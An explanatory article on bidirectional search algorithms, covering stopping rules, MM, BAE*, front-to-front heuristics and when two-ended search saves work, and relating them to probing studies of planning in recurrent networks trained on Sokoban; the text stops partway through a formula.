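# Recognizing bidirectional search inside trained neural networks

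## Searching from both ends, and the networks studied

Bidirectional search finds a route between two points by searching forward from the start and backward from the goal until the two searches meet. Computer scientists have studied hand-written versions since at least 1971. Two groups have since described something similar in neural networks that nobody programmed to search. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) and *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) each examined a network that had learned the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban by trial and error. Both papers report plans that grow from the boxes and also from the squares where the boxes have to end up.

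### States, moves and frontiers

A search problem consists of states and moves. A state is one complete configuration, such as a driver's position on a map or the arrangement of a puzzle, and a move turns one state into another at some cost. A solution is a chain of moves from the start state to a goal state. The searcher usually has only the start state and a rule for generating a state's neighbours, which are the states one move away. Expanding a state means generating all its neighbours. The frontier is the set of states that the search has reached but not yet expanded. The search repeatedly picks a state from the frontier, expands it, and adds the new neighbours to the frontier.

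Search algorithms differ mostly in how they choose which state to expand next. A blind search uses only what it has already found, for instance a state's g-value, the cost of the best path found so far from where the search began to that state. An informed search also uses a heuristic, which estimates the remaining cost from a state to the one the search is trying to reach (the h-value). In Sokoban, one heuristic that is quick to compute adds up each box's distance to its nearest target, ignoring walls. A\*, the standard one-directional algorithm, always expands the frontier state with the lowest sum of g and h.

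A bidirectional search keeps a separate frontier and set of g-values for each direction. Forward g-values measure the cost from the start to a state, and backward g-values measure the cost from a state to the goal. If both sides reach the same state, with a forward g-value of 5 and a backward g-value of 7, the search has found a solution of cost 12, though a lower-cost one may exist.

The benefit of searching from both ends is easiest to see in blind search. Suppose each state has three moves and the solution is 12 moves long. A forward search reaches 3 states after one move, 9 after two, and $3^{12}$ = 531,441 after twelve. Two searches that meet in the middle need only six moves each, which makes 2 × $3^6$ = 1,458 states, about 364 times fewer. *Search Refinements*, a textbook treatment on artint.info, gives the general rule that with b choices per state and a goal k moves away, the work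 falls from about $b^k$ to about $2b^{k/2}$. The work still grows exponentially, and the rule assumes that checking whether the frontiers have met takes almost no computation. It also assumes that every sequence of moves leads to a new state and that no heuristic is available to narrow the forward search, two assumptions that real problems often violate.

### What a backward search needs

Not every problem can be searched backward from the goal. The goal states must be few enough to list, because the backward search starts from them. Being able to recognise a goal state is not enough. In chess, for example, anyone can check whether a position is checkmate, but nobody can list all the checkmates and work back from them. The search must also be able to generate, for any state, the states that could have come just before it.

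This last requirement is slightly weaker than "the moves must be reversible", as people often put it. Kaindl and Kainz (1997), in *Bidirectional Heuristic Search Reconsidered*, use the example of one-way streets. A driver can plan a route backward from the destination without ever driving the wrong way down a street, by working out which streets lead into the destination, then which streets lead into those. The backward search uses the forward moves and their weights, even where the reverse move would have a higher weight or be impossible.

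### Sokoban

Sokoban, which appeared in Japan around 1980, is played on a grid of walls and open squares. A warehouse keeper, called the "agent" in neural network research, moves up, down, left or right and has to get every box onto a target square. The agent pushes a box one square by walking into it, but cannot pull boxes. If there is a wall or another box on the other side of the box, nothing moves.

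Sokoban is hard because the player can't pull boxes. A box pushed into a corner stays there, and if the corner is not a target, the puzzle can no longer be solved, though a careless solver may not notice for hundreds of moves. Four boxes in a two-by-two block can't be moved either. Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

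Sokoban allows backward search, in which the agent pulls boxes instead of pushing them. If a push to the right brought a box onto a target, then before the push the box was one square left of the target and the agent was two squares left of it, so both squares must be free of walls. Takes (2008), in *Sokoban*, built a solver that searches only backward. It starts with all the boxes on targets and pulls them back to their original positions. Because the agent's final position is unknown, there are several goal states. The usual solution is to add one artificial goal state that all of them lead to.

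A solver that pulls boxes can never produce an unsolvable arrangement, because pushing the boxes back along the same squares solves it. Takes could therefore leave out the time-consuming checks for stuck boxes that forward solvers rely on to avoid wasting effort on states that cannot reach the goal. But a backward search can waste effort on solvable arrangements that no sequence of pushes from the actual start would produce.

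Takes's figures also show that counting move sequences can greatly overstate the size of the search. With about 2.5 sensible choices per step and 200 steps to a solution, there are some $2.5^{200}$ move sequences, a number with 80 digits. But for the first puzzle of the original set, Takes counted only 148,501 distinct solvable arrangements (treating agent positions as the same if the agent can walk between them without moving a box). Nearly all of those sequences revisit the same arrangements, so a search that records the arrangements it has reached need not follow them.

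The puzzles in the neural network studies are smaller than most of the original ones. They come from Boxoban, a public collection of computer-generated levels, each with four boxes and four targets on a 10×10 grid. The outer ring is always wall, which leaves an 8×8 area to play on.

### The network

Both studies examine the same type of network, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC). Guez, Mirza and colleagues at DeepMind introduced it in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019) to test whether a network made of ordinary parts could learn to plan without help. Earlier designs had built in some of the structure of a planning algorithm, such as a search tree or a simulator for trying out moves, but the DRC has no such structure. Its training is "model-free", meaning that the network isn't given a model of the game's rules and isn't explicitly trained to learn one. The network takes the board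 as input and outputs a move and an estimate of its future reward, and training adjusts its weights so that rewarded behaviour becomes more likely.

An encoder of a few convolutional layers turns the picture of the board into a grid of numbers, which goes into a stack of three ConvLSTM layers. An LSTM is a recurrent network, meaning it carries a memory from step to step, and it has gates that control what enters and leaves that memory. In a ConvLSTM, the memory is a grid, here with 32 numbers (channels) for each square of the board. The layer updates this memory by convolution, applying the same small block of weights, or kernel, at every square.

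The whole stack runs three times before each move, and each run is called a tick. DRC(3,3) means three layers and three ticks. After the third tick, a small ordinary network uses the result to choose the move. The memory carries over to the next move, so the stack can continue an unfinished computation.

How fast information can cross the board matters for any claim about search. A 3×3 kernel computes a square's new value from that square and its eight neighbours, so one convolution carries information one square. Three layers run for three ticks make nine convolutions in a row for each move. A winding route on an 8×8 board can be longer than nine squares, so a network that extends paths by one square per convolution may need several moves' worth of computation to complete one. Researchers can watch the path grow over those moves.

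The one-square limit has two exceptions. First, the encoder has its own kernels, which in the network that Taufeeque and colleagues studied widen the first view to a 9×9 patch, four squares in each direction. Second, the DRC has a shortcut that Guez and colleagues call pool-and-inject, which takes the average and maximum of each channel over the whole board and feeds them back in at every square. This spreads a summary everywhere at once, but it is a poor way to transmit the details of a route.

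In tests by Guez and colleagues, DRC(3,3) solved 99% of unseen standard-difficulty Boxoban levels after a billion training steps. A large ResNet, a conventional image network, solved 96%, and a network whose structure copies value iteration, a classical planning algorithm, solved 56%.

The two studies of planning did not use the same trained network, and some of the differences could affect what each one learned.

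| | Network of Bush and colleagues | Network of Taufeeque and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 8×8 grid, each square labelled as one of seven types | 10×10 colour image, one pixel per square |
| Encoder kernels | 3×3 | two layers of 4×4 |
| Training | 250 million steps | 2 billion steps |
| Penalty per step | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Reward for solving the level | 10 | 10 |

Both networks also gained 1 point for each box pushed onto a target and lost 1 for each box pushed off one. The penalty per step is the only part of the reward that favours short solutions, and it is small compared with the 10 points for finishing. Taufeeque and colleagues took their network from an earlier paper by an overlapping group, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024).

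### Probes and interventions

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to read a chosen fact from a network's activations, the numbers its units produce for a given input. For each possible answer, the probe multiplies the activations by a learned list of weights and sums the results, then picks the answer with the highest total. Bush and colleagues' smallest probes use only the 32 numbers stored at a single square and have 160 parameters, so they have little ability to solve the puzzle themselves. As a check, the researchers trained the same probes on the raw board. Even a very accurate probe shows only that the information is present, because a network can carry information it never uses.

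Researchers test whether a network uses a representation by intervening on it. In ablation, they remove a component, typically by setting some activations or weights to zero, and measure what the network can no longer do. In activation editing, they change what the activations represent. Bush and colleagues, for example, take a probe's weights for a concept such as "a box will leave this square to the right", add them to the activations at that square, and check whether the agent behaves accordingly. Both kinds of experiment need a control, such as adding a random vector of the same size, because any sufficiently rough interference will change what a network does.

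### Representing a plan, searching for it, and searching from both ends

Three claims about such a network are easy to run together:

1. The network represents a plan, in that its activations carry information about moves well ahead of the next one.
2. The network builds the plan by search, extending and comparing candidate paths over successive rounds of computation.
3. The search runs from both ends.

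A network could represent a plan without searching for it. With enough capacity, it might map familiar layouts directly to complete routes, and a probe would then decode a plan that no search had produced. A network that does search may also do so in only one direction. MuZero, a DeepMind system with an explicit search algorithm, searches only forward from the current position, while a network that computed distances outward from the targets would be searching only backward.

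Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, trained recurrent Sokoban agents that pass through their layers just once per move. They then used Bush and colleagues' type of probe to measure how much of an agent's future path could already be decoded. An agent with four layers began with a more complete plan, but an agent with two layers caught up over the next few moves and played almost equally well. This is good evidence that the agents represent a plan and keep developing it as they move. It doesn't show in which direction the plan grows, because the measurement counts how many of the correct squares are filled in, not the order in which they were filled.

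Bush and colleagues' definition of planning also leaves the direction of search open. The usual definition in reinforcement learning requires an explicit model of the world, which a DRC lacks by design, and Guez and colleagues had avoided this problem by judging planning from behaviour alone. Bush and colleagues instead require that the agent form plans internally, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and be influenced by them in what it does. An agent that searched only forward, or only backward from the targets, could meet all three conditions. Evidence for two-ended search must therefore come from other observations, chiefly where on the board the pieces of a plan first appear and in which direction they extend. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026), which turns Bush and colleagues' findings into a checklist, likewise lists plan representation, plan revision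 and two-ended extension separately.

The textbook meaning of "state" also doesn't fit these networks well. In a textbook search of Sokoban, a state is the position of every box and of the agent, and two frontiers meet when both contain the same state. Bush and colleagues expected a DRC to work with facts about single squares, such as whether a box will leave the square and in which direction, because the game's rules are local and the network's memory has the same layout as the board. The nearest thing to a frontier in such a network is the set of squares where partly built paths currently end. When two of these paths join, that guarantees less than a meeting of two textbook frontiers. The joined paths make a continuous route for one box, but another box may be standing on that route when the time comes, or the agent may be unable to reach the side it needs to push from.

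## When a two-ended search can stop: optimality, meeting frontiers and consistency

Even in a textbook bidirectional search, the path formed when the two frontiers meet may not be optimal. A program that follows the first-contact rule, accepting the first path that joins the two searches, can therefore return the wrong answer, even on a graph with only five states.

### A first meeting on the wrong path

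Two routes lead from the start s to the goal t. The route through m has two edges of cost 5, so it costs 10. The route through a and b has three edges of cost 3, so it costs 9.

Suppose both searches are blind and always expand the frontier state with the lowest g-value. Expanding s puts a (g = 3) and m (g = 5) on the forward frontier. Expanding t puts b (g = 3) and m (g = 5) on the backward frontier. Each search has crossed only one edge, so they have met on the two-edge path through m before finding the cheaper three-edge path. The first-contact rule therefore returns the path through m, which costs 10. One more expansion would have found the cheaper path, which costs 9. Expanding a in the forward search reaches b at a cost of 6, and the backward search already has a path of cost 3 from b to t.

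Some programs count a meeting only when both searches have expanded the same state, not just reached it, but that doesn't help here. The searches expand a and b at cost 3, then both expand m at cost 5, so they still meet at m first. Holte, Felner and colleagues (2017), in *MM*, credit this observation to Stuart Dreyfus, who made it in 1967, after at least one book had published the faulty rule.

Dreyfus also noticed that the searches can stop expanding at that moment if a final check follows. The check covers every state that one side has expanded and the other has only reached, in case a lower-cost path runs through it. In the example, b is such a state, and the path through it has cost 6 + 3 = 9. *Parallel Point-to-Point Shortest Paths and Batch Queries* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025) states the modern form as a theorem that two blind lowest-cost-first searches may stop once both have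 expanded a common state, however they took turns. The answer is then the lowest-cost path found so far, which need not pass through the common state.

### Stopping when nothing cheaper can remain

The general stopping rule compares two numbers. U is the lowest cost of any complete path found so far, and it starts at infinity. The other is a lower bound on the cost of every path the search has not yet found. The search can stop when U is no greater than this bound, because U is then the optimal cost.

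For a blind search, a suitable lower bound is

$$g_{\min,F} + g_{\min,B} + \varepsilon,$$

where the first two terms are the lowest g-values on the forward and backward frontiers and ε is the cost of the cheapest edge in the graph. Any undiscovered path has to pass through a state on the forward frontier, which costs at least the first term. Later it has to pass through a state on the backward frontier, from which the rest of the route costs at least the second. Between the two lies at least one edge that neither search has crossed. In the example the cheapest edge costs 3, and the rule works out as follows.

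| Just expanded | Forward frontier | Backward frontier | U | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s and t | a (3), m (5) | b (3), m (5) | 10 | 3 + 3 + 3 = 9 |
| a, forward | m (5), b (6) | b (3), m (5) | 9 | 5 + 3 + 3 = 11 |

After the first row, a path of cost 9 is still possible, so the search continues. After the second row, it stops with the right answer. The oldest rule of this kind, which Nicholson published in 1966, has no ε term, so its bound after the second row would be only 8 and the search would also have to expand b.

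Parallel programs process many states at once and out of order, so they often can't determine whether a g-value is final. Dong and colleagues give a different rule for these programs, in which each search skips any state whose current g-value is at least U/2. This is safe because, if a path shorter than U remains to be found, every state on it lies less than U/2 from s or less than U/2 from t. Neither search skips its own half of that path, so the halves eventually join. In the example, U = 10, so both searches skip m and can still find the route through a and b. A neural network that updates a whole board at once is more like these parallel programs than like a program that expands one state at a time, although it would still need some record of U.

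### When first contact is enough

The first-contact rule does give an optimal path if all steps have the same weight and each search expands whole layers in turn. A layer is all the states at a given number of steps from where that search began.

Suppose the forward search has reached every state within i steps of s, the backward search has reached every state within j steps of t, and they have not met. Then the shortest path is longer than i + j steps, so $C^* \geq i + j + 1$. Otherwise, some state on that path would lie within i steps of s and j steps of t, and both searches would have reached it.

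Now the forward search expands its next layer. Each new state is i + 1 steps from s. If the backward search has already reached one of these states, that state is at most j steps from t, so the joined path has at most i + j + 1 steps. No path can be shorter than that, so the joined path is optimal. The argument is the same if the backward search expands next.

Both conditions are necessary. The five-state graph shows how the search can fail when costs are unequal. If one side follows a promising branch without finishing its layers, it may reach the meeting state by a detour, which the first joined path then includes. All moves in Sokoban have equal cost, but they include the agent's walks between pushes, so the shortest route for a box isn't always part of the shortest solution.

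### Keeping each search to its own half

A heuristic makes stopping harder, because each search now expands states in order of g + h, usually written f, and so no longer spreads outward evenly. Ira Pohl, who designed the first widely known bidirectional heuristic search, showed that Dreyfus's condition fails in this case. Pohl's replacement stops when

$$U \leq \max(f_{\min,F},\, f_{\min,B}).$$

If the heuristics never overestimate, each of the two minimum f-values is a lower bound on any path still to be found, so the search can use the larger one.

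Pohl's rule returns optimal paths but doesn't control how far each search travels. Holte and colleagues report that in one experiment by Barker and Korf, a bidirectional algorithm called BS\* often expanded states 13 steps deep in each direction, though the solutions were at most 16 steps long. Much of the point of searching from both ends is to avoid such depths. Their own algorithm, MM (for "meet in the middle"), prevents this with a change to the order of expansion. It gives each state on the forward frontier the priority

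$$\mathrm{pr}_F(n) = \max\big(g_F(n) + h_F(n),\; 2g_F(n)\big),$$

does the same on the backward frontier, and always expands the state with the lowest value on either side.

MM never expands a state whose g-value is above C\*/2. Such a state has 2g > C\*, so its priority value is above C\*. The claim therefore follows if MM always has a state with a lower priority value to expand until it has found an optimal path.

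Any optimal path that MM has not yet found contains a forward frontier state $u$ and, further along, a backward frontier state $v$, with an unexplored stretch between them. The two known parts and the gap add up to $C^*$, so $g_F(u)$ and $g_B(v)$ cannot both exceed $C^*/2$. Suppose $g_F(u)$ does not, so that $2g_F(u) \leq C^*$. Because the heuristic never overestimates, $g_F(u) + h_F(u) \leq C^*$ as well, so the priority of $u$ is at most $C^*$. MM will therefore expand $u$ before any state with priority above $C^*$. Once MM has found an optimal path, $U$ equals $C^*$, and MM stops before expanding any state with a higher priority.

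"Meeting in the middle" here refers to a limit on how far each search goes; the two searches need not touch at the midpoint. For instance, if every edge into the goal costs more than C\*/2, the backward search of a blind version expands only the goal, and the forward search does all the other expansions. A refined version, MMe, replaces 2g with 2g + ε. Holte and colleagues prove that MMe never expands the same state from both sides.

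A heuristic can make MM expand more states, whereas A\* with a consistent non-zero heuristic cannot expand more states than a blind search in the same direction. *Bidirectional Search That Is Guaranteed to Meet in the Middle* (Holte, Felner and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment on the pancake puzzle, where the player sorts a stack by flipping its top part. In it, MM expanded four times as many states with a heuristic as without one. The heuristic can raise the priority values of states on the solution path above those of useless states elsewhere, and MM then expands the useless ones first.

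The halfway point is not always the best place to meet. Shaham, Felner and colleagues, in *The Minimal Set of States that Must be Expanded*, generalise MM with a fraction p between 0 and 1:

$$\mathrm{pr}_F(n) = \max\left(f_F(n),\; \frac{g_F(n)}{p}\right), \qquad \mathrm{pr}_B(n) = \max\left(f_B(n),\; \frac{g_B(n)}{1-p}\right).$$

The forward search now stays within pC\* of the start and the backward search within (1 − p)C\* of the goal. The same proof works because on an undiscovered optimal path either $g_F(u) \leq pC^*$ or $g_B(v) \leq (1-p)C^*$. Setting p to 1/2 gives MM, 1 gives ordinary A\*, and 0 gives A\* run backward from the goal.

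The best p depends on how quickly each side grows. If every step has the same cost and each state has $b_F$ choices going forward and $b_B$ going backward, the two searches are equally large when $b_F^{\,pC^*} = b_B^{\,(1-p)C^*}$, which gives $p = \log b_B / (\log b_F + \log b_B)$. Shaham and colleagues print the formula with $b_F$ in the numerator, but that would send the faster-growing search further. With four choices forward and two backward, the forward search should cover a third of the cost. Real problems rarely grow this regularly, and Shaham and colleagues know of no general way to find the best p before solving the problem. They prove that a best p always exists, as measured by the must-expand pairs that any optimal algorithm has to handle.

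The midpoint guarantee also depends on searching for the shortest path. *Bidirectional Search for Longest Paths* (2026) describes XMM, which adapts MM to seek the longest path and uses the priority min(2h, g + h). XMM postpones states that seem to be past the midpoint, where g exceeds h. But heuristics for longest-path problems overestimate the remaining length, so XMM may expand a state that is past the midpoint but doesn't appear to be.

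### The frontiers do meet

When Pohl tested bidirectional heuristic search in 1971, it did worse than searching in one direction. The accepted explanation was that the two frontiers missed each other, which Pohl compared to missiles flying past one another. In his 1980 textbook, Nilsson reprinted the picture and conjectured that such a search might expand twice as many states as a one-directional search. Researchers then spent years designing ways to steer the frontiers together.

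Kaindl and Kainz showed that the explanation was wrong. They ran BS\*, an improved version of Pohl's algorithm, on the 15-puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles around a 4×4 frame. It solved 59 of 100 standard puzzles with the memory available. On average, its two searches first met after BS\* had generated 7.2% of the states it would generate in total, and the path they found was 6.3% longer than optimal. BS\* found an optimal path after generating 22.4% of the states. It generated the rest, more than three-quarters of the total, only to prove that no shorter path existed.

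Pohl's stopping rule explains why the proof takes so long. U = C\* satisfies the rule only when at least one frontier has no state left with f below C\*. In Pohl's original algorithm, one of the two searches must therefore expand every such state, which is nearly all the work A\* would have done alone in that direction, and the other search's work is added to that.

Nilsson's factor of two is possible, but for a different reason. In Pohl's algorithm, the frontiers pass through each other after they meet, so both searches explore the same region. Kaindl and Kainz proved that Pohl's algorithm expands close to twice as many states as A\* if the problem looks the same from both ends and f-values rarely repeat. BS\* avoids this duplication by not expanding states that the other side has already expanded.

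These percentages come from one type of puzzle and one heuristic, and the 41 puzzles on which the search ran out of memory were probably the harder ones. How early the frontiers meet also depends on the heuristic. *Front-to-End Bidirectional Heuristic Search with Near-Optimal Node Expansions* (Chen, Holte and colleagues, 2017) cites subsequent work by Barker and Korf in which strong heuristics made the frontiers meet later. Still, finding a good path and proving it optimal are separate tasks, and the proof can take most of the effort. This matters for learned planners because Sokoban gives no reward for proving that a path is optimal.

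### Admissible and consistent heuristics

The guarantees above rest on properties of the heuristic. Write d(u, v) for the cost of the cheapest path from u to v. The two heuristics are admissible if, for every state n,

$$h_F(n) \leq d(n, t) \qquad \text{and} \qquad h_B(n) \leq d(s, n).$$

They are consistent if, for every pair of states u and v,

$$h_F(u) \leq d(u, v) + h_F(v) \qquad \text{and} \qquad h_B(v) \leq d(u, v) + h_B(u).$$

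In other words, moving from u to v can't reduce the estimated cost to the goal by more than the move costs. The Sokoban heuristic that sums the boxes' distances to their nearest targets is consistent because a push moves one box by one square, which lowers the total by at most 1, and walking leaves the total unchanged.

A consistent heuristic that is zero at its target is also admissible, as setting v = t in the forward inequality shows. But an admissible heuristic can be inconsistent. Suppose u is 6 steps from the goal and its neighbour v is 5 steps from it. Estimates of 5 for u and 1 for v are both admissible, since neither is too high, but they are inconsistent, because 5 is more than the one step to v plus the estimate of 1 from there. When the search moves from u to v, its estimate of the whole path's length drops by 3, although the actual length hasn't changed.

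Such drops can cause a search to expand a state before finding an optimal path to it, and then have to expand it again. With a consistent heuristic, A\* and MMe already have an optimal path to a state when they first expand it. MM still finds optimal paths with a heuristic that is admissible but not consistent, provided it can reopen states this way.

### What consistency adds to a two-ended search

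Consistency has a further use that exists only when there are two searches. Once the forward search has reached n, it knows a real cost from the start, $g_F(n)$. The backward heuristic has its own estimate of the same cost, $h_B(n)$. The difference between them measures how far the backward heuristic falls short at n, compared with the best path found so far. BAE\*, which Sadhukhan published in 2013 and other researchers later rediscovered under the name DIBBS, adds this difference to f:

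$$b_F(n) = g_F(n) + h_F(n) + \big(g_F(n) - h_B(n)\big) = 2g_F(n) + h_F(n) - h_B(n).$$

The backward value $b_B$ has the same form with F and B exchanged. BAE\* expands the state with the lowest b on the chosen side and stops when

$$U \leq \frac{b_{\min,F} + b_{\min,B}}{2}.$$

For example, suppose the forward search has found the shortest route to a state, with length 4, and the heuristics estimate that the state is 3 from the goal and 1 from the start. Its f-value is 4 + 3 = 7. The backward heuristic is too low by 3, which raises the b-value to 10. Because the heuristic is consistent, its estimate for any backward frontier state whose route to the start runs through this one must also be at least 3 below the length of that route.

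The bound is correct for a reason that takes only a few lines. Take an undiscovered optimal path with forward frontier state u and backward frontier state v, as in the proof for MM. Adding their b-values gives

$$2g_F(u) + 2g_B(v) + \big[h_F(u) - h_F(v)\big] + \big[h_B(v) - h_B(u)\big].$$

By consistency, neither bracket can exceed d(u, v), so the sum is at most $2g_F(u) + 2g_B(v) + 2d(u, v)$, which is 2C\*, and half of it is at most C\*. Replacing the b-values of u and v with the lowest on each frontier cannot increase the total, so the bound never exceeds C\* while an optimal path remains undiscovered. The proof would fail with admissibility alone, because admissibility does not limit the brackets.

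Another way to combine A\* with two-ended search leads to the same formula. The obvious approach is to run A\* from both ends, each with its own heuristic, and stop when the searches touch. Dong and colleagues explain why this gives wrong answers. Running A\* with a consistent heuristic h is equivalent to running a blind search on a graph where each edge from u to v has the altered length

$$w'(u, v) = w(u, v) - h(u) + h(v).$$

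If the forward search uses $h_F$ and the backward search uses $h_B$, the same edge has a different length in each search. The two searches then run on graphs with different weights, so a stopping rule for blind search no longer applies.

The usual fix is to give the forward search the averaged heuristic $(h_F - h_B)/2$ and the backward search its negative, $(h_B - h_F)/2$. The two add up to zero at every state, so each edge has the same altered length in both directions. Because the original heuristics are consistent, no altered length is negative. Every route from s to t changes in length by the same amount, so the shortest route stays the shortest, and the rules for blind search are valid again. Dong and colleagues say this steers both searches toward the region halfway between the two ends.

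The forward search now orders its states by $g_F + (h_F - h_B)/2$, which is half of BAE\*'s b-value. BAE\* can therefore be seen as a blind two-ended search on a graph whose edge costs the heuristics have raised or lowered. It doesn't share MM's limit, however, because the middle of the altered graph may not be the middle of the original. Holte and colleagues give an example with an optimal path of five steps, each of cost 1. The alteration reduces the cost of each of the last three steps to zero, so the backward search expands a state three steps from the goal before the forward search has taken its second step.

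Searching past the middle does not seem to hurt BAE\* much. In *On Parallel External-Memory Bidirectional Search*, Siag, Shperberg and colleagues (2024) tested versions of BAE\*, MM and A\* that store their frontiers on disk. They used 15- and 24-tile sliding puzzles and a four-peg Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. BAE\* increasingly outperformed the others as the problems became harder, even with strong heuristics.

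### Aiming at the other frontier

The heuristics so far are front-to-end: each estimates the cost from a state on the frontier to the far end of the problem, ignoring what the opposite search has found. A front-to-front heuristic aims at the opposite frontier instead. For the forward search it is

$$h_F(n) = \min_{m \in \mathrm{Open}_B} \big(h(n, m) + g_B(m)\big),$$

where $\mathrm{Open}_B$ is the backward frontier and h(n, m) estimates the cost between any two states. The search estimates only the gap between the frontiers and adds the known cost of the rest. Estimates tend to be more accurate over short distances, so the total is usually closer to the truth.

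Kaindl and Kainz showed that the frontiers were not missing each other, which was the problem researchers had adopted this method to fix. The method still reduces the number of states expanded, because its estimates are better. It does not guarantee that the frontiers meet in the middle, though several papers claimed that it did. Its main drawback is the computation needed to compare each new state with every state on the opposite frontier, which may hold millions.

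*Front-to-Attractors* (Zou, Saleem and Likhachev, 2026) reduces the number of comparisons by representing the frontier with a small set of earlier states, called attractors. The best known paths to a group of frontier states all pass through the same attractor. The forward search computes h(n, a) + g(a) for each backward attractor a and takes the minimum. If the best path from a frontier state m to the goal passes through a, then a consistent h makes h(n, a) + g(a) no greater than h(n, m) + g(m). The new estimate is therefore never higher than the front-to-front one, and the search still returns optimal paths.

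The results below are averages for mazes and the 15-puzzle, with counts in thousands. The middle three rows use the same simple bidirectional algorithm with different heuristics.

| Method | Maze: states expanded | Maze: heuristic evaluations | Maze: time (ms) | 15-puzzle: states expanded | 15-puzzle: time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A\* | 185 | 185 | 534 | 340 | 2,745 |
| Front-to-end | 280 | 281 | 1,100 | 307 | 2,746 |
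| Front-to-front | 134 | 34,907 | 1,043 | 20 | 118,263 |
| Front-to-attractors | 138 | 3,120 | 660 | 307 | 4,374 |
| BAE\* (front-to-end) | 143 | 143 | 258 | 151 | 1,205 |

In the mazes, attractors kept nearly all the benefit of front-to-front search with about one eleventh of the evaluations. On the 15-puzzle they gave no benefit, because the goal remained an attractor. When the goal is an attractor, the minimum always falls on it, and the estimate is the same as the front-to-end one. Zou and colleagues tried adding attractors nearer the frontier, which cut the number of states expanded to 108,000 but raised the time to 19 seconds. BAE\* was the fastest method on both problems. When a further test artificially slowed each expansion, one version of the attractor method was the fastest, so it may suit problems where generating states is slow.

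If a trained network runs a front-to-front search, moving the end of one partial path should change where the other one heads, whereas in a front-to-end search each half of the plan would grow the same way whatever the other half was doing.

### Accepting a path within a known margin

Stopping at first contact can return a path arbitrarily worse than the best one. If the edges in the five-state graph cost 100 and 100 on the route through m, and 1, 1 and 1 on the other route, the searches still meet first at m. The first-contact rule then returns a path of cost 200, although one of cost 3 exists.

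A weaker guarantee than optimality is often enough. Bounded-suboptimal search takes a number W ≥ 1 and guarantees a path of cost at most W × C\*. It stops when U is at most W times the lower bound. With the original edge costs, U is 10 and the lower bound is 9 at first contact, so a search with W = 1.2 could stop there. With the altered costs, the lower bound is 3, so the search would continue.

Many algorithms also multiply the heuristic by a weight W, which draws the search more strongly toward its target. Shperberg, Morad and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Bounded-Suboptimal Heuristic Search with Consistent Heuristics*, review how this affects two-ended search. Weighted MM uses the priority g + max(g, W × h), which is the same as MM's when W = 1. It keeps a looser form of the midpoint guarantee, in which neither search expands a state with a g-value above W × C\*/2. Each search may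 therefore cover up to 60% of the optimal cost at W = 1.2, and all of it at W = 2.

Their own algorithm does the same for BAE\*, but has to decide what to do with the error term. Its forward priority is

$$g_F + W h_F + \lambda\,(g_F - h_B),$$

with λ no larger than W. Shperberg and colleagues prove that this value is never more than W times the original b-value. The average of the lowest values on the two frontiers is therefore at most W × C\*, and a path that costs no more than this average is within the promised margin. As with BAE\* itself, the guarantee requires consistent heuristics.

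The choice of λ involves a tradeoff between finding a path and proving that it is good enough. The error term helps with the proof by raising the lower bound. But it tends to be largest for states far from where their search began, which a search has to expand to complete a path. Shperberg and colleagues therefore expect a large λ to work best when the heuristic is weak and W is close to 1, since proof is then the harder part, and a small λ to work best when the heuristic is accurate or W is large. In their experiments, no algorithm was best under all conditions.

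Some planners deliberately stop a search when the frontiers first meet, then improve the path. *Optimal Kinodynamic Motion Planning Through Anytime Bidirectional Heuristic Search* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026) describes one for robots whose movements must obey physical dynamics. The planner samples a batch of possible robot states, searches from both ends, and stops that search as soon as the frontiers intersect. It then samples only states that could lie on a better path and searches again, repeating this until time runs out. On a simulated quadrotor and a simpler test system, it found a first path faster than the comparison planners did.

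## When searching from both ends saves work

A backward search saves work because the forward search doesn't have to explore states far from the start. A good heuristic also lets the forward search skip many of those states, so adding a backward search saves less. If the heuristic is good enough, the backward search adds more work than it saves.

### Barker and Korf's argument

Barker and Korf (2015) built a general argument on this overlap in *Limitations of Front-to-End Bidirectional Heuristic Search*. They call a heuristic weak if a one-directional search using it expands most of its states beyond the midpoint of the solution, and strong if the search expands most of them before the midpoint.

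If a heuristic is weak enough, adding it to a blind two-ended search that meets in the middle saves no work. The heuristic rules out states whose f-value exceeds C\*, which are mostly states with high g-values. When the heuristic is this weak, all of those states lie beyond the midpoint, where the blind search expands nothing anyway.

With a strong heuristic, the second search tends to add more work than it saves. Suppose A\* expands 1,000 states in either direction, 900 of them before the midpoint. Stopping the forward search halfway saves 100 expansions, but the backward search then needs 900 of its own, for a total of 1,800. Barker and Korf concluded that a two-ended heuristic search will usually lose either to A\* or to a blind two-ended search.

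They measured how much of the work falls before the midpoint in seven puzzles. The average was 96% for the 24-puzzle, 90% for Rubik's Cube, 57% for the pancake puzzle, 31% for the four-peg Towers of Hanoi and 6% for peg solitaire. As the argument predicts, blind two-ended search was the fastest method on all ten of their 21-disk Hanoi problems, counting the time to build the heuristic. On three puzzles with strong heuristics, A\* expanded between 11% and 20% fewer states on average than BS\*. On those puzzles, BS\* generated 86% to 96% of its states before finding its optimal path, which was much later than in Kaindl and Kainz's tests.

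Barker and Korf knew that their argument was not a proof. They gave a small graph as a counterexample, on which bidirectional heuristic search expands 12 states, A\* expands 13, and bidirectional search without a heuristic expands 14. They also showed that the gap can be made arbitrarily large, but they thought such graphs were unlikely in practice.

The argument also assumes that the two directions are about equally hard, which isn't true of many real problems, and that the searches meet near the midpoint, which they don't in several newer algorithms. No one can tell whether a heuristic is weak or strong in this sense without first solving the problem.

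### Pairs of states that a search cannot skip

A theory published two years later does without both assumptions. It starts from a known fact about one-directional search: with a consistent heuristic, any algorithm that guarantees optimal paths has to expand every state with an f-value below C\*. A two-ended search has more freedom, because it can often avoid expanding a state on one side by doing more on the other. Eckerle, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Sufficient Conditions for Node Expansion in Bidirectional Heuristic Search*, showed that the obligation falls on pairs. For a state u reached from the start and a state v reached from the goal, let

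$$lb(u,v) = \max\{f_F(u),\; f_B(v),\; g_F(u) + g_B(v)\}.$$

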